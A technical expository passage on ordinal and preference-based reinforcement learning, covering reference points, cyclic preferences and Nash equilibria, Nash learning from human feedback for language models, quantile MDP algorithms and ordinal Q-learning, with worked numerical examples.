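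When ties count as wins, the optimal policy can even lose to the existing policy more often than it beats it. Suppose the existing policy in the two-state example usually takes the first action but occasionally the second, yielding 3% "none", 85% "small" and 12% "big". The induced rewards are then 0.03, 0.88 and 1, and policy A is optimal with a score of 0.88. Yet A gets the better reward in only 3% of comparisons with the existing policy, gets the worse one in 12%, and ties in the other 85%. If ties count as half wins instead, A scores 0.455, below the 0.5 that the existing policy scores against itself, and B is optimal with about 0.755.

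Half wins thus make the score easier to interpret, because anything above 0.5 means more wins than losses, but they also make the model slightly less general. With four levels, the middle step is half the sum of the reference's shares of r2 and r3, and it can never exceed half the distance from r1 to r4. If a designer thinks the middle step, from "dangerous" to "mildly dangerous", matters more than the other two together, no reference can represent that preference. Under either of the other conventions, a suitable reference always exists.

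### Levels missing from the reference

A good reference contains few bad rewards, and this creates a problem for Weng's robot. Suppose its designer picks an acceptable path with eight safe and two mildly dangerous steps. Without discounting, the induced rewards are as follows (again a calculation from the formulas, not a result of Weng's):

| A tie counts as | "very dangerous" | "dangerous" | "mildly dangerous" | "safe" |
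|---|---|---|---|---|
| a win | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| half a win | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| no win | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Under all three conventions, the robot is indifferent between a dangerous step and a very dangerous one, although the designer ranked the very dangerous step as worse. If ties don't count, it is also indifferent between these and a mildly dangerous step. The score still agrees weakly with stochastic dominance, since a dominated path never scores higher than the path that dominates it, but a path of ten very dangerous steps ties with a path of ten dangerous ones.

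The levels that remain distinct can also have the wrong weights. When ties count as wins, the reference path scores 0.84, while another ten-step path, with nine safe steps and one very dangerous one, scores 0.9. This second path also scores higher under the other two conventions. A designer who chose the reference because it avoids serious danger would therefore get a robot that accepts a very dangerous step to avoid two mildly dangerous ones.

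One fix is to use a policy as the reference instead of a single path. On slippery ground, even a robot following a careful policy has some chance of sliding into a dangerous zone, so the policy's expected counts include levels that a single ten-step path may not. Another fix is to give every level a small share of the reference, say 1%. Either fix lets the robot distinguish "dangerous" from "very dangerous", but if the added shares are small, the differences between the bad levels are also small and do little more than break ties.

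Weng's suggestion of averaging several histories allows a larger correction, because the designer can mix in a bad path, such as one where half the steps are dangerous and half very dangerous. For the robot to prefer the original path to the one with a very dangerous step, this bad path must make up more than about 55% of the mixture if ties count as wins, 35% if they count as half a win, and 17% if they don't count. At such weights the reference no longer describes acceptable behaviour. To choose the weight, the designer must also decide how many mildly dangerous steps are as bad as one very dangerous step, which is the kind of judgement the reference point was supposed to make unnecessary.

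## Comparing policies with each other

A designer who can't settle on a reference point could compare two policies directly by drawing a reward from each and preferring the policy that more often yields the better reward. This rule requires only a ranking of the reward levels, and it agrees with stochastic dominance. Weng calls it a natural idea but rejects it because the comparisons can form cycles.

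With only three reward levels, cycles cannot occur. Multiplying out the chances of winning and losing (a step Weng doesn't take) shows that one policy beats another exactly when it has the higher value of

(share of r3 − share of r1) / (1 + share of r2).

The rule gives each policy its own value, so it ranks all policies consistently. In the two-state example, policy A has the value 0 and policy B has the value 0.6, and B does yield the better reward in 80% of comparisons with A. No such formula exists for longer scales.

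### A cycle with five levels

Weng's counterexample, which he adapted from Perny and Pomerol, has three policies and five levels. Out of every 100 rewards, they yield:

| Policy | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | r5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 49 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| N′ | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| N″ | 0 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

N beats N′ whenever N yields r4, which has probability 0.51. N′ beats N″ whenever N″ yields r2, which also has probability 0.51. N″ beats N if N″ yields r5, which has probability 0.49, or if N″ yields r2 while N yields r1, which has probability 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.25. N″ therefore beats N with a total probability of about 0.74, so each of the three policies loses to another more often than not.

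The cycle arises because the rule counts wins regardless of their size, not because the ranking of the levels is wrong. N is one level better than N′ when it wins and two levels worse when it loses, but the rule uses only the counts of 51 wins and 49 losses.

A fixed reference cannot produce a cycle, because it gives every policy a single score. The next table uses each of the three policies as the reference in turn, with ties counted as half a win:

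| Reference | Score of N | Score of N′ | Score of N″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| N′ | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| N″ | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Each row gives a consistent ranking of the three policies, but no two rows give the same ranking. The cycle appears only when the designer changes rows between comparisons, comparing N with N′ in one row and N′ with N″ in another. A designer who kept replacing the reference with the policy that scores best against it would go from N to N″, then to N′, then back to N.

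### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

Peter Fishburn developed a theory of choice in the 1980s that allows such cycles. Instead of a number for each outcome, as in expected utility theory, it uses a number for each pair of outcomes, φ(x, y), the strength with which the decision maker prefers x to y. The function is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y), and it is bilinear, meaning that it extends to gambles by averaging over both sides:

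φ(p, q) = the sum over all x and y of p(x) × q(y) × φ(x, y).

The decision maker prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is positive. If φ(x, y) is the difference between two utilities, u(x) − u(y), the theory reduces to expected utility. If φ is 1 when x is better, −1 when it is worse and 0 for a tie, then φ(p, q) is the chance that p beats q minus the chance that q beats p. Weng rejected this second rule, which uses only the order of the outcomes. It does not guarantee transitivity, which is half of his first axiom.

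When the preferences form a cycle, no single policy is best. But a designer can let the agent choose a policy at random before it starts, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that with finitely many policies some such mixture is unbeaten: no policy wins against it more often than it loses. In Weng's example, N beats N′ by a margin of 0.02 (0.51 − 0.49), N′ beats N″ by 0.02, and N″ beats N by 0.48. Let x, y and z be the probabilities of choosing N, N′ and N″. The mixture breaks even against each policy if

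against N: 0.48z = 0.02y

against N′: 0.02x = 0.02z

against N″: 0.02y = 0.48x.

So x equals z, and y is 24 times as large. The agent should follow N′ about 92% of the time and each of the others about 4% of the time. Each policy's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. N′ has the highest probability because N, the only policy that beats it, loses to N″ by a wide margin.

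The mixture is also a reference point that the designer doesn't have to choose. All three policies score exactly 0.5 against it, so the rewards it induces make them equally good. The drawback is that an agent maximizing those rewards has no reason to mix the policies in the right proportions, or at all.

A designer may also dislike leaving the choice to chance. Avoiding chance does little harm in this example, since N′ alone still wins 49% of its comparisons with N, its worst opponent, but it can do more harm in others. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) uses three dice as its running example. Die A has one 1 and five 4s, die B has five 3s and one 6, and die C has three 2s and three 5s. A beats B in 25 of 36 cases, B beats C in 21 and C beats A in 21. The unbeaten mixture is to roll A, B and C with probabilities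 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13, while a player who always rolls the same die loses in at least 21 of 36 cases to an opponent who rolls the die that beats it.

### Finding the mixture in an MDP

*Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) applies Fishburn's theory to MDPs that end after a fixed number of steps. The method compares the final outcomes of whole runs, such as the total money won, rather than single rewards, so the best action can again depend on what the agent has already collected. Suppose an agent holds 2 or 5 points with equal probability and wants to finish with at least 11. It can take a gamble that adds 7 points with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise, or one that adds 9 or nothing with equal probability. Always taking the second gamble succeeds half the time. Taking the first gamble with 5 points and the second with 2 succeeds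 55% of the time. The method therefore adds the running total to the state.

In principle the designer could list every deterministic policy, compute all the margins and solve the resulting game. There are far too many policies for that, so the algorithm (a "double oracle" method) builds up a short list:

1. Start with any one policy.
2. Find the unbeaten mixture of the policies on the list.
3. Find the policy that does best against this mixture. This is an ordinary MDP in which a final outcome x earns the reward φ(x, mixture), so the mixture serves as a reference point.
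4. If that policy beats the mixture, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the five-level example, the algorithm starts from N′ and first adds N. Because N beats N′, the mixture for this list is N alone, and the best reply to N is N″. With all three policies on the list, the algorithm finds the 4–92–4 mixture, which nothing beats, and stops.

The researchers tested the method on the Spanish version of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*. The contestant answers up to 15 questions for rising sums, can use each of three lifelines once, and can leave with the money at any point. In the simpler of two models of the game, the unbeaten strategy is a mixture of three policies with probabilities of 0.07, 0.39 and 0.54. It tends to use the lifelines early to secure a decent sum, while the policy with the highest expected winnings saves them for the hard questions.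 The unbeaten strategy wins more money than that policy in 44% of games and less in 25%, compared with 48% and 30% in the more detailed model. Its average winnings are lower in both models.

Weng's claim that a designer can do better than the optimal policy in a single run holds in the quiz show, because the comparison is between whole games. Adding the running total to the state is practical here. In the detailed model, it increased the number of states from 136 to 496, and the computation took 9 seconds. In grid worlds with 100 to 400 states, the number grew to thousands or tens of thousands, and some computations took half an hour.

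Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem harder. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017) proved in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* that finding the best deterministic plan in a decision tree is NP-hard, while finding the best randomized one takes polynomial time. Under expected utility, a designer never faces this choice because some deterministic plan is always optimal.

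### Learning the mixture from experience

Unlike the double oracle method, the 2016 algorithm does not need the transition probabilities or have to store every policy in the mixture. It records how often each final outcome has occurred and uses these frequencies as the reference point. After each episode it updates the frequencies, while Q-learning adjusts the policy towards the best reply. The frequencies change more and more slowly, which gives the policy time to catch up. Gilbert and colleagues proved that, apart from the effect of random exploration, the frequencies converge to those of an unbeaten mixture.

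The agent's current policy need not converge. On the dice problem, the agent kept switching between A, B and C, and their overall frequencies traced shrinking triangles around the target. The agent learns a pattern of behaviour over many episodes, which is of little use to a designer who wants to stop training and keep the last policy.

The researchers also simulated a car race in which finishing is better than elimination and a faster finish is better than a slower one. Driving faster raises the risk of leaving the track. An ordinary Q-learning agent needs a numeric penalty for elimination, so they trained three such agents with different penalties, using the negative of the finishing time as the reward for completing the course. The agent that learned from the order alone was eliminated in 41% of races and otherwise finished in 5.29 time units on average. Its results against the others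 were:

| Penalty for elimination | Opponent eliminated | Opponent's average time | Ordinal agent wins | Ordinal agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 37% | 36% |
| 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 48% | 34% |
| 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 54% | 34% |

The ordinal agent did better in every comparison, but only by one percentage point against the lowest penalty, 10. A designer who happened to choose that penalty would have done almost as well. The advantage of the ordinal agent is that the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty.

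### Nash learning and self-play

Developers of language models also choose between scoring options one by one and comparing them in pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two responses they prefer, and a reward model then gives each response a number. These numbers are usually linked to people's choices by the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same logistic formula as Weng and colleagues' model of an unreliable tutor. Because each response gets a single number, the reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

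Suppose N, N′ and N″ in the five-level example are three responses with the win rates given above, and the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards put N″ first and predict that it beats N′ 58% of the time, but it wins only 49%. A model trained to maximize these rewards would always give N″, whereas the unbeaten mixture gives it 4% of the time.

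*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Training becomes a game in which two policies compete to produce the response people prefer. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, and because this game is symmetric, both players can use the same one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this shared policy a von Neumann winner. It is the same idea as the unbeaten mixture, but with responses in place of MDP policies.

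In practice the game usually includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the approach to image-generating diffusion models, writes the objective as

probability that π1 beats π2 − τ × KL(π1, reference) + τ × KL(π2, reference),

where KL measures how far a policy is from the reference and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The first player maximizes this expression and the second minimizes it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes the equilibrium unique. But it can also move the equilibrium a long way. In the five-level example, suppose the initial model gives the three responses equally often and τ is 0.1. The equilibrium then gives N 12%, N′ 39% and N″ 49% of the time (solving the equations numerically), and N″ beats it in about 52.5% of comparisons. The margins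 of 0.02 are too small to matter next to the penalty, so the solution is no longer unbeaten.

Self-play methods use the symmetry of the game to train one model instead of two. In self-play preference optimization, the model generates several responses to a prompt, a preference model estimates how often each one beats the others, and the update raises the probability of those that win more than half the time. When preferences are cyclic, the current model can cycle like the dice player while the average of all its versions approaches the equilibrium. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes such a guarantee for Direct Nash Optimization, whose successive models converge "on average". To deploy that average, a developer would have to keep the old models and pick one at random for each request. Munos and colleagues designed their algorithm, Nash-MD, so that the last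 policy converges. At each step, the current policy competes against a blend of itself and the initial policy.

The evidence that these methods improve language models is harder to interpret. In its largest run, a practical version of Direct Nash Optimization brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a length-corrected win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test of instruction following. GPT-4 Turbo also served as the annotator and supplied the example answers during training. The win rate therefore doesn't measure how people would judge the responses, or how much of the benefit came from handling preference cycles rather than from learning from a stronger model.

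It would help to know how cyclic the preferences are. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes splitting them into a transitive and a cyclic part. A simple way to do this in the five-level example is to add up the margins around the cycle, which total 0.52, and assign a third of that, about 0.17, to each comparison as its cyclic part. The remaining margins rank N″ above N′ and N′ above N, by 0.15 each. The cyclic part is larger than either step in the ranking, so a single score per response misses much of the preference structure. If the cyclic part were 0.01, a developer could safely ignore it.

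### Whether cyclic preferences are irrational

The classic objection to cyclic preferences is that other people can exploit anyone who holds them. Someone who prefers N to N′, N′ to N″ and N″ to N should be willing to pay a little for each exchange, and after three exchanges has the original policy and less money. Weng likewise concludes that the direct comparison cannot define a rational preference. The unbeaten mixture prevents this kind of exploitation, because a designer who has adopted it has no reason to pay for any alternative.

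Another oddity, however, is that losing a rarely used option can reverse the choice between the other two. In the five-level example, the mixture uses N′ 92% of the time and N″ only 4%. If N″ becomes unavailable, N beats N′, and the share of N′ drops to zero. This can't happen with a fixed reference, because the scores of N and N′ don't depend on what else is available.

Supporters of Nash learning reply that the preferences of a group can cycle even if every member is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An accurate model of what a randomly chosen annotator would say must reproduce this cycle, and no reward model can. The survey on human feedback also describes transitivity as an assumption that human feedback need not satisfy.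 The case for Nash learning over a reward model depends on how often preferences cycle in practice.

Individuals can violate transitivity too. Gilbert and colleagues cite Fishburn's 1991 review for the claim that researchers have widely observed this. Intransitive choices needn't be mistakes, since Hazen and Bordley (1991) show that a "suspicious" person who maximizes expected utility can act as if following Fishburn's theory. Such a person treats the prizes as information about the odds, for instance by suspecting that an event with an unusually generous prize is unlikely.

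Neither defence applies to Weng's own example, which has one designer, known probabilities and a consistent ranking of five levels. The cycle there comes entirely from counting wins without regard to their size. Counting this way is right for the racing driver, because a win by a second is worth as much as a win by a minute, but wrong for the robot in hostile terrain if its designer thinks one very dangerous step is much worse than a mildly dangerous one.

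## Fixing a probability instead of a reference point

In the reference-point model, the designer fixes a reference point, and the agent tries to beat it as often as possible. For cases where no reference point is obvious, Weng proposed in 2012 that the designer instead fix the share of rewards that may fall below some level, and that the agent make that level as high as possible. With a share of 5%, the agent looks for the highest level such that no more than 5% of its rewards are worse. This level is a quantile of the policy's rewards, and for a share of one half it is the median.

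The two rules are most alike when the reference is a single level. The quantile rule in effect sets that level to the highest one that some policy can match or beat with the required probability, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

### Lower and upper quantiles

Let τ be the share that the designer fixes. For a given policy, let F_i be the share of rewards at level r_i or worse. As before, G_i is the share at r_i or better. Weng defines two quantiles:

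lower quantile = the lowest level r_i for which F_i ≥ τ

upper quantile = the highest level r_i for which G_i ≥ 1 − τ

They usually coincide. In the two-state example, policy A yields only "small", and policy B yields 20% "none" and 80% "big", so the choice depends on whether τ is above or below 0.2:

| Share τ | Quantile of A | Quantile of B | Selected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | "small" | "none" | A |
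| Exactly 0.2 | "small" | "none" (lower) or "big" (upper) | Depends on the convention |
| Above 0.2 | "small" | "big" | B |

When the lower and upper quantiles differ, the designer has to choose one of them or a level in between. A pessimist chooses the lower quantile and selects A, while an optimist chooses the upper one and selects B. A designer who chooses "small", which lies between them, is indifferent between A and B.

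The rule needs only the ranking, because it counts how many rewards lie on each side of a level and doesn't use the distance between levels. The designer still has to choose one number, τ, however many levels there are. Since τ is a probability, nobody has to assign numerical values to the rewards.

The discount factor can matter as much as a reward value. At a discount factor of 0.5, a share of 0.25 selects policy B. At 0.9, policy B yields about 31% "none", so the same share selects policy A.

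### Why a deterministic policy is enough

Weng proved that for any given starting state, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal under the quantile rule. The agent therefore never has to choose at random, whereas the unbeaten mixtures of the previous section required it to. Every policy has the same expected counts as some stationary policy, possibly a randomized one, and the counts of a randomized stationary policy are a weighted average of those of deterministic ones. If none of these deterministic policies yields "big" often enough, their average doesn't either. A mixture's quantile therefore can't be higher than the best quantile among its parts.

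To find the policy, Weng uses linear programs, which minimize or maximize a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns x(s, a) are the expected discounted numbers of times that the policy takes action a in state s. They have to be non-negative and satisfy one equation for each state s:

sum of x(s, a) over all actions a = [1 if s is the starting state, otherwise 0] + β × [sum of x(s′, a) × P(s′, a, s) over all s′ and a].

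In words, the agent can be in a state only if it started there or moved there in an earlier step. Each solution corresponds to a stationary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, a') over all actions a'.

There is one program for each reward level r_i. It minimizes the sum of x(s, a) over all state-action pairs whose reward is r_i or worse. The designer solves the programs from r1 upwards and stops at the first level whose minimum is at least τ/(1 − β). That level is the best lower quantile any policy can achieve. In the two-state example, starting from state 1, the results are:

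| Rewards to minimize | Smallest count | As a share | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "none" | 0 | 0 | A |
| "small" or worse | 0.4 | 0.2 | B |
| "big" or worse | 2 | 1 | Any |

For the median, the threshold τ/(1 − β) is 1. Only the third program's value reaches it, so the best median is "big". The second program, which minimizes the share of rewards below "big", gives policy B. For τ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, which the second program's value already reaches. The best quantile is then "small", and the first program gives policy A.

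Each program is about as large as the one for an ordinary MDP, and there are at most n of them. Weng also gives a single program meant to find the upper quantile directly, but as printed, one of its constraints multiplies unknowns together, so it isn't linear. The programs in the sequence are linear, and a version that finds upper quantiles maximizes the count of rewards at r_i or better.

### Dependence on the starting state

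In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be optimal from every state. Weng shows with a three-level example that this fails for the median. In some later state the agent can follow plan C or plan D. It reaches that state only half the time, and otherwise it ends up elsewhere and has to follow plan E. Leaving aside the reward of the first step, the shares are:

| | r1 | r2 | r3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
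| Plan C | 48% | 0 | 52% | r3 |
| Plan D | 38% | 62% | 0 | r2 |
| Plan E | 60% | 40% | 0 | r1 |
| Half C, half E | 54% | 20% | 26% | r1 |
| Half D, half E | 49% | 51% | 0 | r2 |

Plan C is better when judged from the later state, where its median is r3, but plan D is better when judged from the start. The median stays above r1 only if r1 makes up less than half of all rewards. Plan E exceeds that limit by 10 percentage points. Plan D is 12 points below the limit, which is enough to offset E, but plan C is only 2 points below it, which is not enough.

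This reversal violates consistency, the condition that guaranteed an optimal policy at every point in Colaço Carr and colleagues' theorem. It can also occur in the two-state example with τ = 0.55, where policy B is optimal from state 1. From state 2, every policy first collects one "none", which makes up half of the total count. The total is then 50% "none" under policy A and 60% under policy B, so A gets "small" and B only "none". An agent that starts in state 2 should therefore plan to follow A, but one step later, in state 1, B is optimal under the same rule.

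The agent has to either keep to its plan or choose again in each state. In Weng's example, an agent that chooses again switches to C and gets a median of r1, measured from the start, when it could have had r2. In two later papers on quantiles, Hugo Gilbert, Weng and others have the agent keep to its original plan, which is called resolute choice. They mention a compromise, in which the agent picks a plan that is reasonably good from every point onward, but leave it for future work.

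### Outcomes below the quantile

Suppose the designer of Weng's robot fixes τ at 0.05. One policy yields 94% "safe" and 6% "mildly dangerous" steps, and another yields 96% "safe" and 4% "very dangerous" steps. The first policy's τ-quantile is "mildly dangerous" and the second's is "safe", so the robot chooses the second. It would make the same choice if "very dangerous" meant certain destruction, because the rule limits how often rewards fall below the quantile but not how bad those rewards are.

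Weng counts this insensitivity as an advantage, because extreme values and small changes away from the quantile don't affect the optimal policy. That is reasonable if the extreme levels are unreliable measurements, but not if they represent the accidents the designer most wants to avoid.

The rule also leaves many ties, because n levels allow at most n different quantiles. For example, following policy B with probability 0.7 and A otherwise yields 14% "none", 30% "small" and 56% "big", which has the same median as B. Weng suggests breaking ties by the share of rewards better than the quantile.

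Li and Sun (2017), in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, apply a different tie-break to the end states of a process. Among the policies with the best quantile, they keep those with the smallest chance of ending below it. Among those, they then optimize the quantile for a larger share, and so on. If the robot's designer used 1% first and 5% second, the robot would choose the policy without "very dangerous" steps, because the other policy's 1% quantile is "very dangerous". But the designer must now choose several shares, and the smallest takes absolute priority, as in the lexicographic rules. Disasters that make up less than 1% of outcomes can also still go unnoticed.

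### Quantiles of whole runs

Weng's 2012 rule uses the quantile of single rewards. Most other work on quantiles in MDPs uses the quantile of whole-run outcomes, which can lead to a different choice. For example, the two coin-tossing policies described earlier have the same 30% quantile for single rewards, "very dangerous". But if the designer ranks ten-step runs by their number of safe steps, the 30% quantile is zero safe steps for the policy that tosses one coin at the start and four for the policy that tosses a new coin at every step.

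*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) finds policies for this criterion by binary search. Each round sets a target outcome and finds the policy with the best chance of reaching it by solving an MDP with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If that chance is at least 1 − τ, the search raises the target, and otherwise it lowers it. With m possible outcomes, about log2(m) rounds are enough. As in the double oracle method, the policy also depends on what the agent has collected so far.

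One of their examples shows why a stationary policy may not be enough. An agent can take a sure reward of 1 and stop, or it can gamble. The gamble has a 90% chance of giving −1 and ending the process, and a 10% chance of giving 1 and letting the agent choose again. The discount factor is 0.9 and τ is 0.95. Always gambling has a quantile of 0.1, and taking the sure reward has a quantile of 1. Gambling once and then taking the sure reward has a quantile of 1.9, because 10% of runs earn 1 + 0.9. The other 90% of runs end at −1, but those losses don't affect the 0.95 quantile.

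Service companies use quantiles because they want nearly all customers to be well served, not just the average one. Amazon, for example, has reported optimizing the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services. Gilbert and colleagues therefore also tested their method on a data centre that has to decide at each step how many servers to keep on. Each state of the model consists of the number of active servers and the number of waiting jobs, which gives 2,700 states with 30 servers. But they report only how long the computation took for 20, 30 and 40 servers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the quantile policy serves customers better. They compared the quantile policy with the policy that maximizes expected reward on a random MDP with 100 states, whose rewards they had adjusted to produce a skewed distribution of results. There the expected-reward policy had only a low chance of a high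 reward, and the quantile policy did better in the worst tenth of cases.

All these experiments used numeric rewards. The method accepts any ranking of runs, but if the designer ranks runs by total reward, the ranking depends on the numbers assigned to single steps. A run with one "big" and one "none" ranks above a run with two "small" only if "big" is worth more than twice "small". The designer must therefore still compute the totals, although using a quantile means they don't have to say how much better one total is than another.

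### Carrying the share forward

An agent can avoid the reversal between plans C and D by changing which quantile it compares during a run. Suppose the percentages in that example describe the final outcomes of whole runs. For the median to be r2, the agent can end at r1 in at most 50% of all runs. Plan E ends there in 60% of its half of the runs, which leaves at most 40% for the other half. Plan D stays within that limit at 38%, but plan C exceeds it at 48%. When the agent chooses between C and D, it should therefore compare their 40% quantiles instead of their medians, and D has the better 40% quantile.

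Li and colleagues turned this idea into a recursion in 2022. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, give it in a form that amounts to

v(s, τ) = the maximum over actions a and shares q of { R(s, a) + β × [the minimum over next states s′ of v(s′, q(s′))] },

where the shares q(s′), weighted by the transition probabilities, may add up to at most τ. The agent divides its allowance for bad outcomes among the possible next states and takes the part belonging to the state it reaches.

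Dividing the allowance requires knowing the transition probabilities. Hau and colleagues avoid this by drawing the next share at random between 0 and 1. Quantiles at random shares reproduce the distribution they are taken from, so the agent can estimate the quantile it needs from experience. They prove that a smoothed version of their Q-learning algorithm converges.

In their tests of the underlying method on seven small problems, its policies had a 25% quantile at least as high as that of every rival. In a gambling problem the quantile was 4.78, compared with 3.14 for the policy that maximizes expected reward. But the advantage over the best rival was often small, and on two of the problems four other risk-sensitive methods did equally well.

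An earlier learning algorithm comes closer to Weng's original aim, because it needs only a ranking of the end states. In *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Weng, 2016), the agent keeps a guess of the best end state it can reach with probability 1 − τ. It uses Q-learning to improve its chance of reaching that target, which moves up when the chance is high enough and down when it isn't. As in the algorithm that learns unbeaten mixtures, the target moves more and more slowly. On the quiz show from the previous section, with τ = 0.3, the target settled near the fourth end state, which the agent could reach or exceed about 70% of the time. Gilbert and Weng did not prove that the algorithm converges, and they did not compare it with another method in their test.

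### How much data and computation quantiles need

Quantiles are hard to learn because a small error in a probability can change them a lot. If plan C yielded r1 in 51% of cases instead of 48%, its median would drop from r3 to r1, while an average would hardly change.

*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities. After each episode, the agent plans for the most favourable probabilities that are still plausible. The paper bounds the agent's total shortfall from the best quantile policy. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. But the bound also contains the factor (2/κ)^(H+1), where H is the number of steps per episode and κ is the smallest jump in the relevant distributions. With κ =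 0.1 and ten steps, this factor is about 2 × 10^14. The paper also leaves open how to carry out the planning step efficiently.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (August 2026), Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian removed the exponential dependence on the number of steps. Their agent plans with an average of the quantiles just below τ and narrows this band over time. The shortfall now depends on ρ, the smallest distance, over all deterministic policies, between τ and the probability of falling below the quantile. The smoothing can cause losses in about exp(τ/ρ) episodes. For the median, that is roughly 150 episodes if ρ is 0.1, but 72 billion if it is 0.02, the distance for plan C. They also proved that on some MDPs every algorithm's shortfall grows in proportion to 1/ρ, so some dependence on ρ is unavoidable.

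Computing the quantile of a total exactly can be hard even when the agent has nothing to learn or decide. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues proved that the problem is PP-hard for an MDP with two states and one action, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-hard problems mentioned earlier. Each random step can add a different amount, so the number of possible totals may double with every step. Weng's quantiles of single rewards avoid this difficulty because they depend only on the expected counts, which linear programs handle efficiently.

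The researchers had to replace the exact planner with an approximation for their experiment. The agent sells an asset within ten periods. In each period it sees an offer between 0 and 24 and either accepts it or waits. After the first offer, all values are equally likely. After 2,000 episodes with τ = 0.5, the agent's accumulated shortfall in the median was 1.15, compared with 9.13 for a standard method that maximizes expected reward. These results are averaged over three runs and measured against an approximate benchmark.

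The learned policies become more demanding as τ rises. In the first period, the displayed policy accepts offers of at least 14 for τ = 0.1, at least 22 for τ = 0.5 and only 24 for τ = 0.9. The threshold of 14 for τ = 0.1 is too low. An agent could instead hold out for at least 19 until the last period and then accept any offer. After it rejects the first offer, nine remain, and the chance that all of them are below 19 is (19/25)^9, or about 8.5%, so its 10% quantile is 19. The approximate planner does not find this plan because it applies the full 10% again in every period instead of carrying forward what is left of it.

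## Training agents on ordinal rewards and comparisons

Weng's procedure requires known transition probabilities and a reference point. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt built agents that need neither. These agents estimate how often each action leads to each reward level and score the available actions against one another. A 2026 preprint describes agents that also do without reward levels and learn only from judgements about which of two runs went better.

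### Ordinal Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning keeps one number for the value of each action in each state. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, replace this number with a list that has one entry per reward level. After each step, the agent computes a target,

target = one reward of the level just received + β × [the list for the best action in the next state],

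and moves the old list a small part of the way towards it. If learning succeeds, the lists contain Weng's expected counts.

To choose an action, the agent turns the lists into shares. It then scores each action by its average chance of yielding a better reward than the other actions in the same state, counting ties as half a win.

In the two-state example, an agent that follows policy A compares getting "small" forever with taking the second action once and then returning to A. The second option yields 50% "big", 37.5% "small" and 12.5% "none". It scores about 0.69 against 0.31 for the first action, so the agent switches to B. Once it follows policy B, the second action still wins, by 0.65 to 0.35, so the agent stays with B. It would stay even if "big" were only slightly better than "small".

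For problems with too many states to list, Zap and colleagues use a separate neural network for each action to predict that action's counts. They tested both versions on two tasks from Gym, a collection of standard test problems, keeping only the order of the tasks' numeric rewards. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part pendulum up to a given height.

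On CartPole, the ordinal version of plain Q-learning reached the top score of 200 sooner than the numeric version. On Acrobot, the numeric version learned faster at first, but after 10,000 episodes both succeeded in about 30% of episodes. With neural networks, both versions succeeded almost every time after 1,000 episodes. The ordinal agents needed more computing time, about twice as much with neural networks on Acrobot.

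The researchers also trained numeric agents on altered rewards, to imitate a designer who had not tuned the numbers. These agents did much worse. With neural networks, they succeeded in only 60% of Acrobot episodes, and their scores stayed below 100 in the short CartPole runs, where the other two versions came close to 150.

However, the alteration subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided by 100, which preserves the relative distances between rewards. In Acrobot, each step normally gives −1 and reaching the target gives 0. The altered rewards are 0 and 0.01. At the discount factor of 0.9 the researchers used, this divides the differences between discounted totals by 1,000 and leaves the best policy unchanged. The numeric agents therefore failed because their learning settings didn't suit such small numbers, much like the agents in Booth and colleagues' study whose rewards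 differed by a factor of about 100. The ordinal agents usefully avoid this problem. But the experiment doesn't test numbers with the wrong distances, such as 0, 9, 10 in place of 0, 1, 2, and Acrobot couldn't be used to test them because it has only two reward levels.

### A different reference in every state

The score in ordinal Q-learning implicitly compares each action with a reference point, the pooled rewards of all actions in the state. The action with the highest score is also the most likely to beat a reward drawn at random from that pool, since comparing an action with itself adds the same half win for every action. Ranking actions by score therefore can't produce a cycle within a state. But each state has its own pool, which changes as the agent learns.

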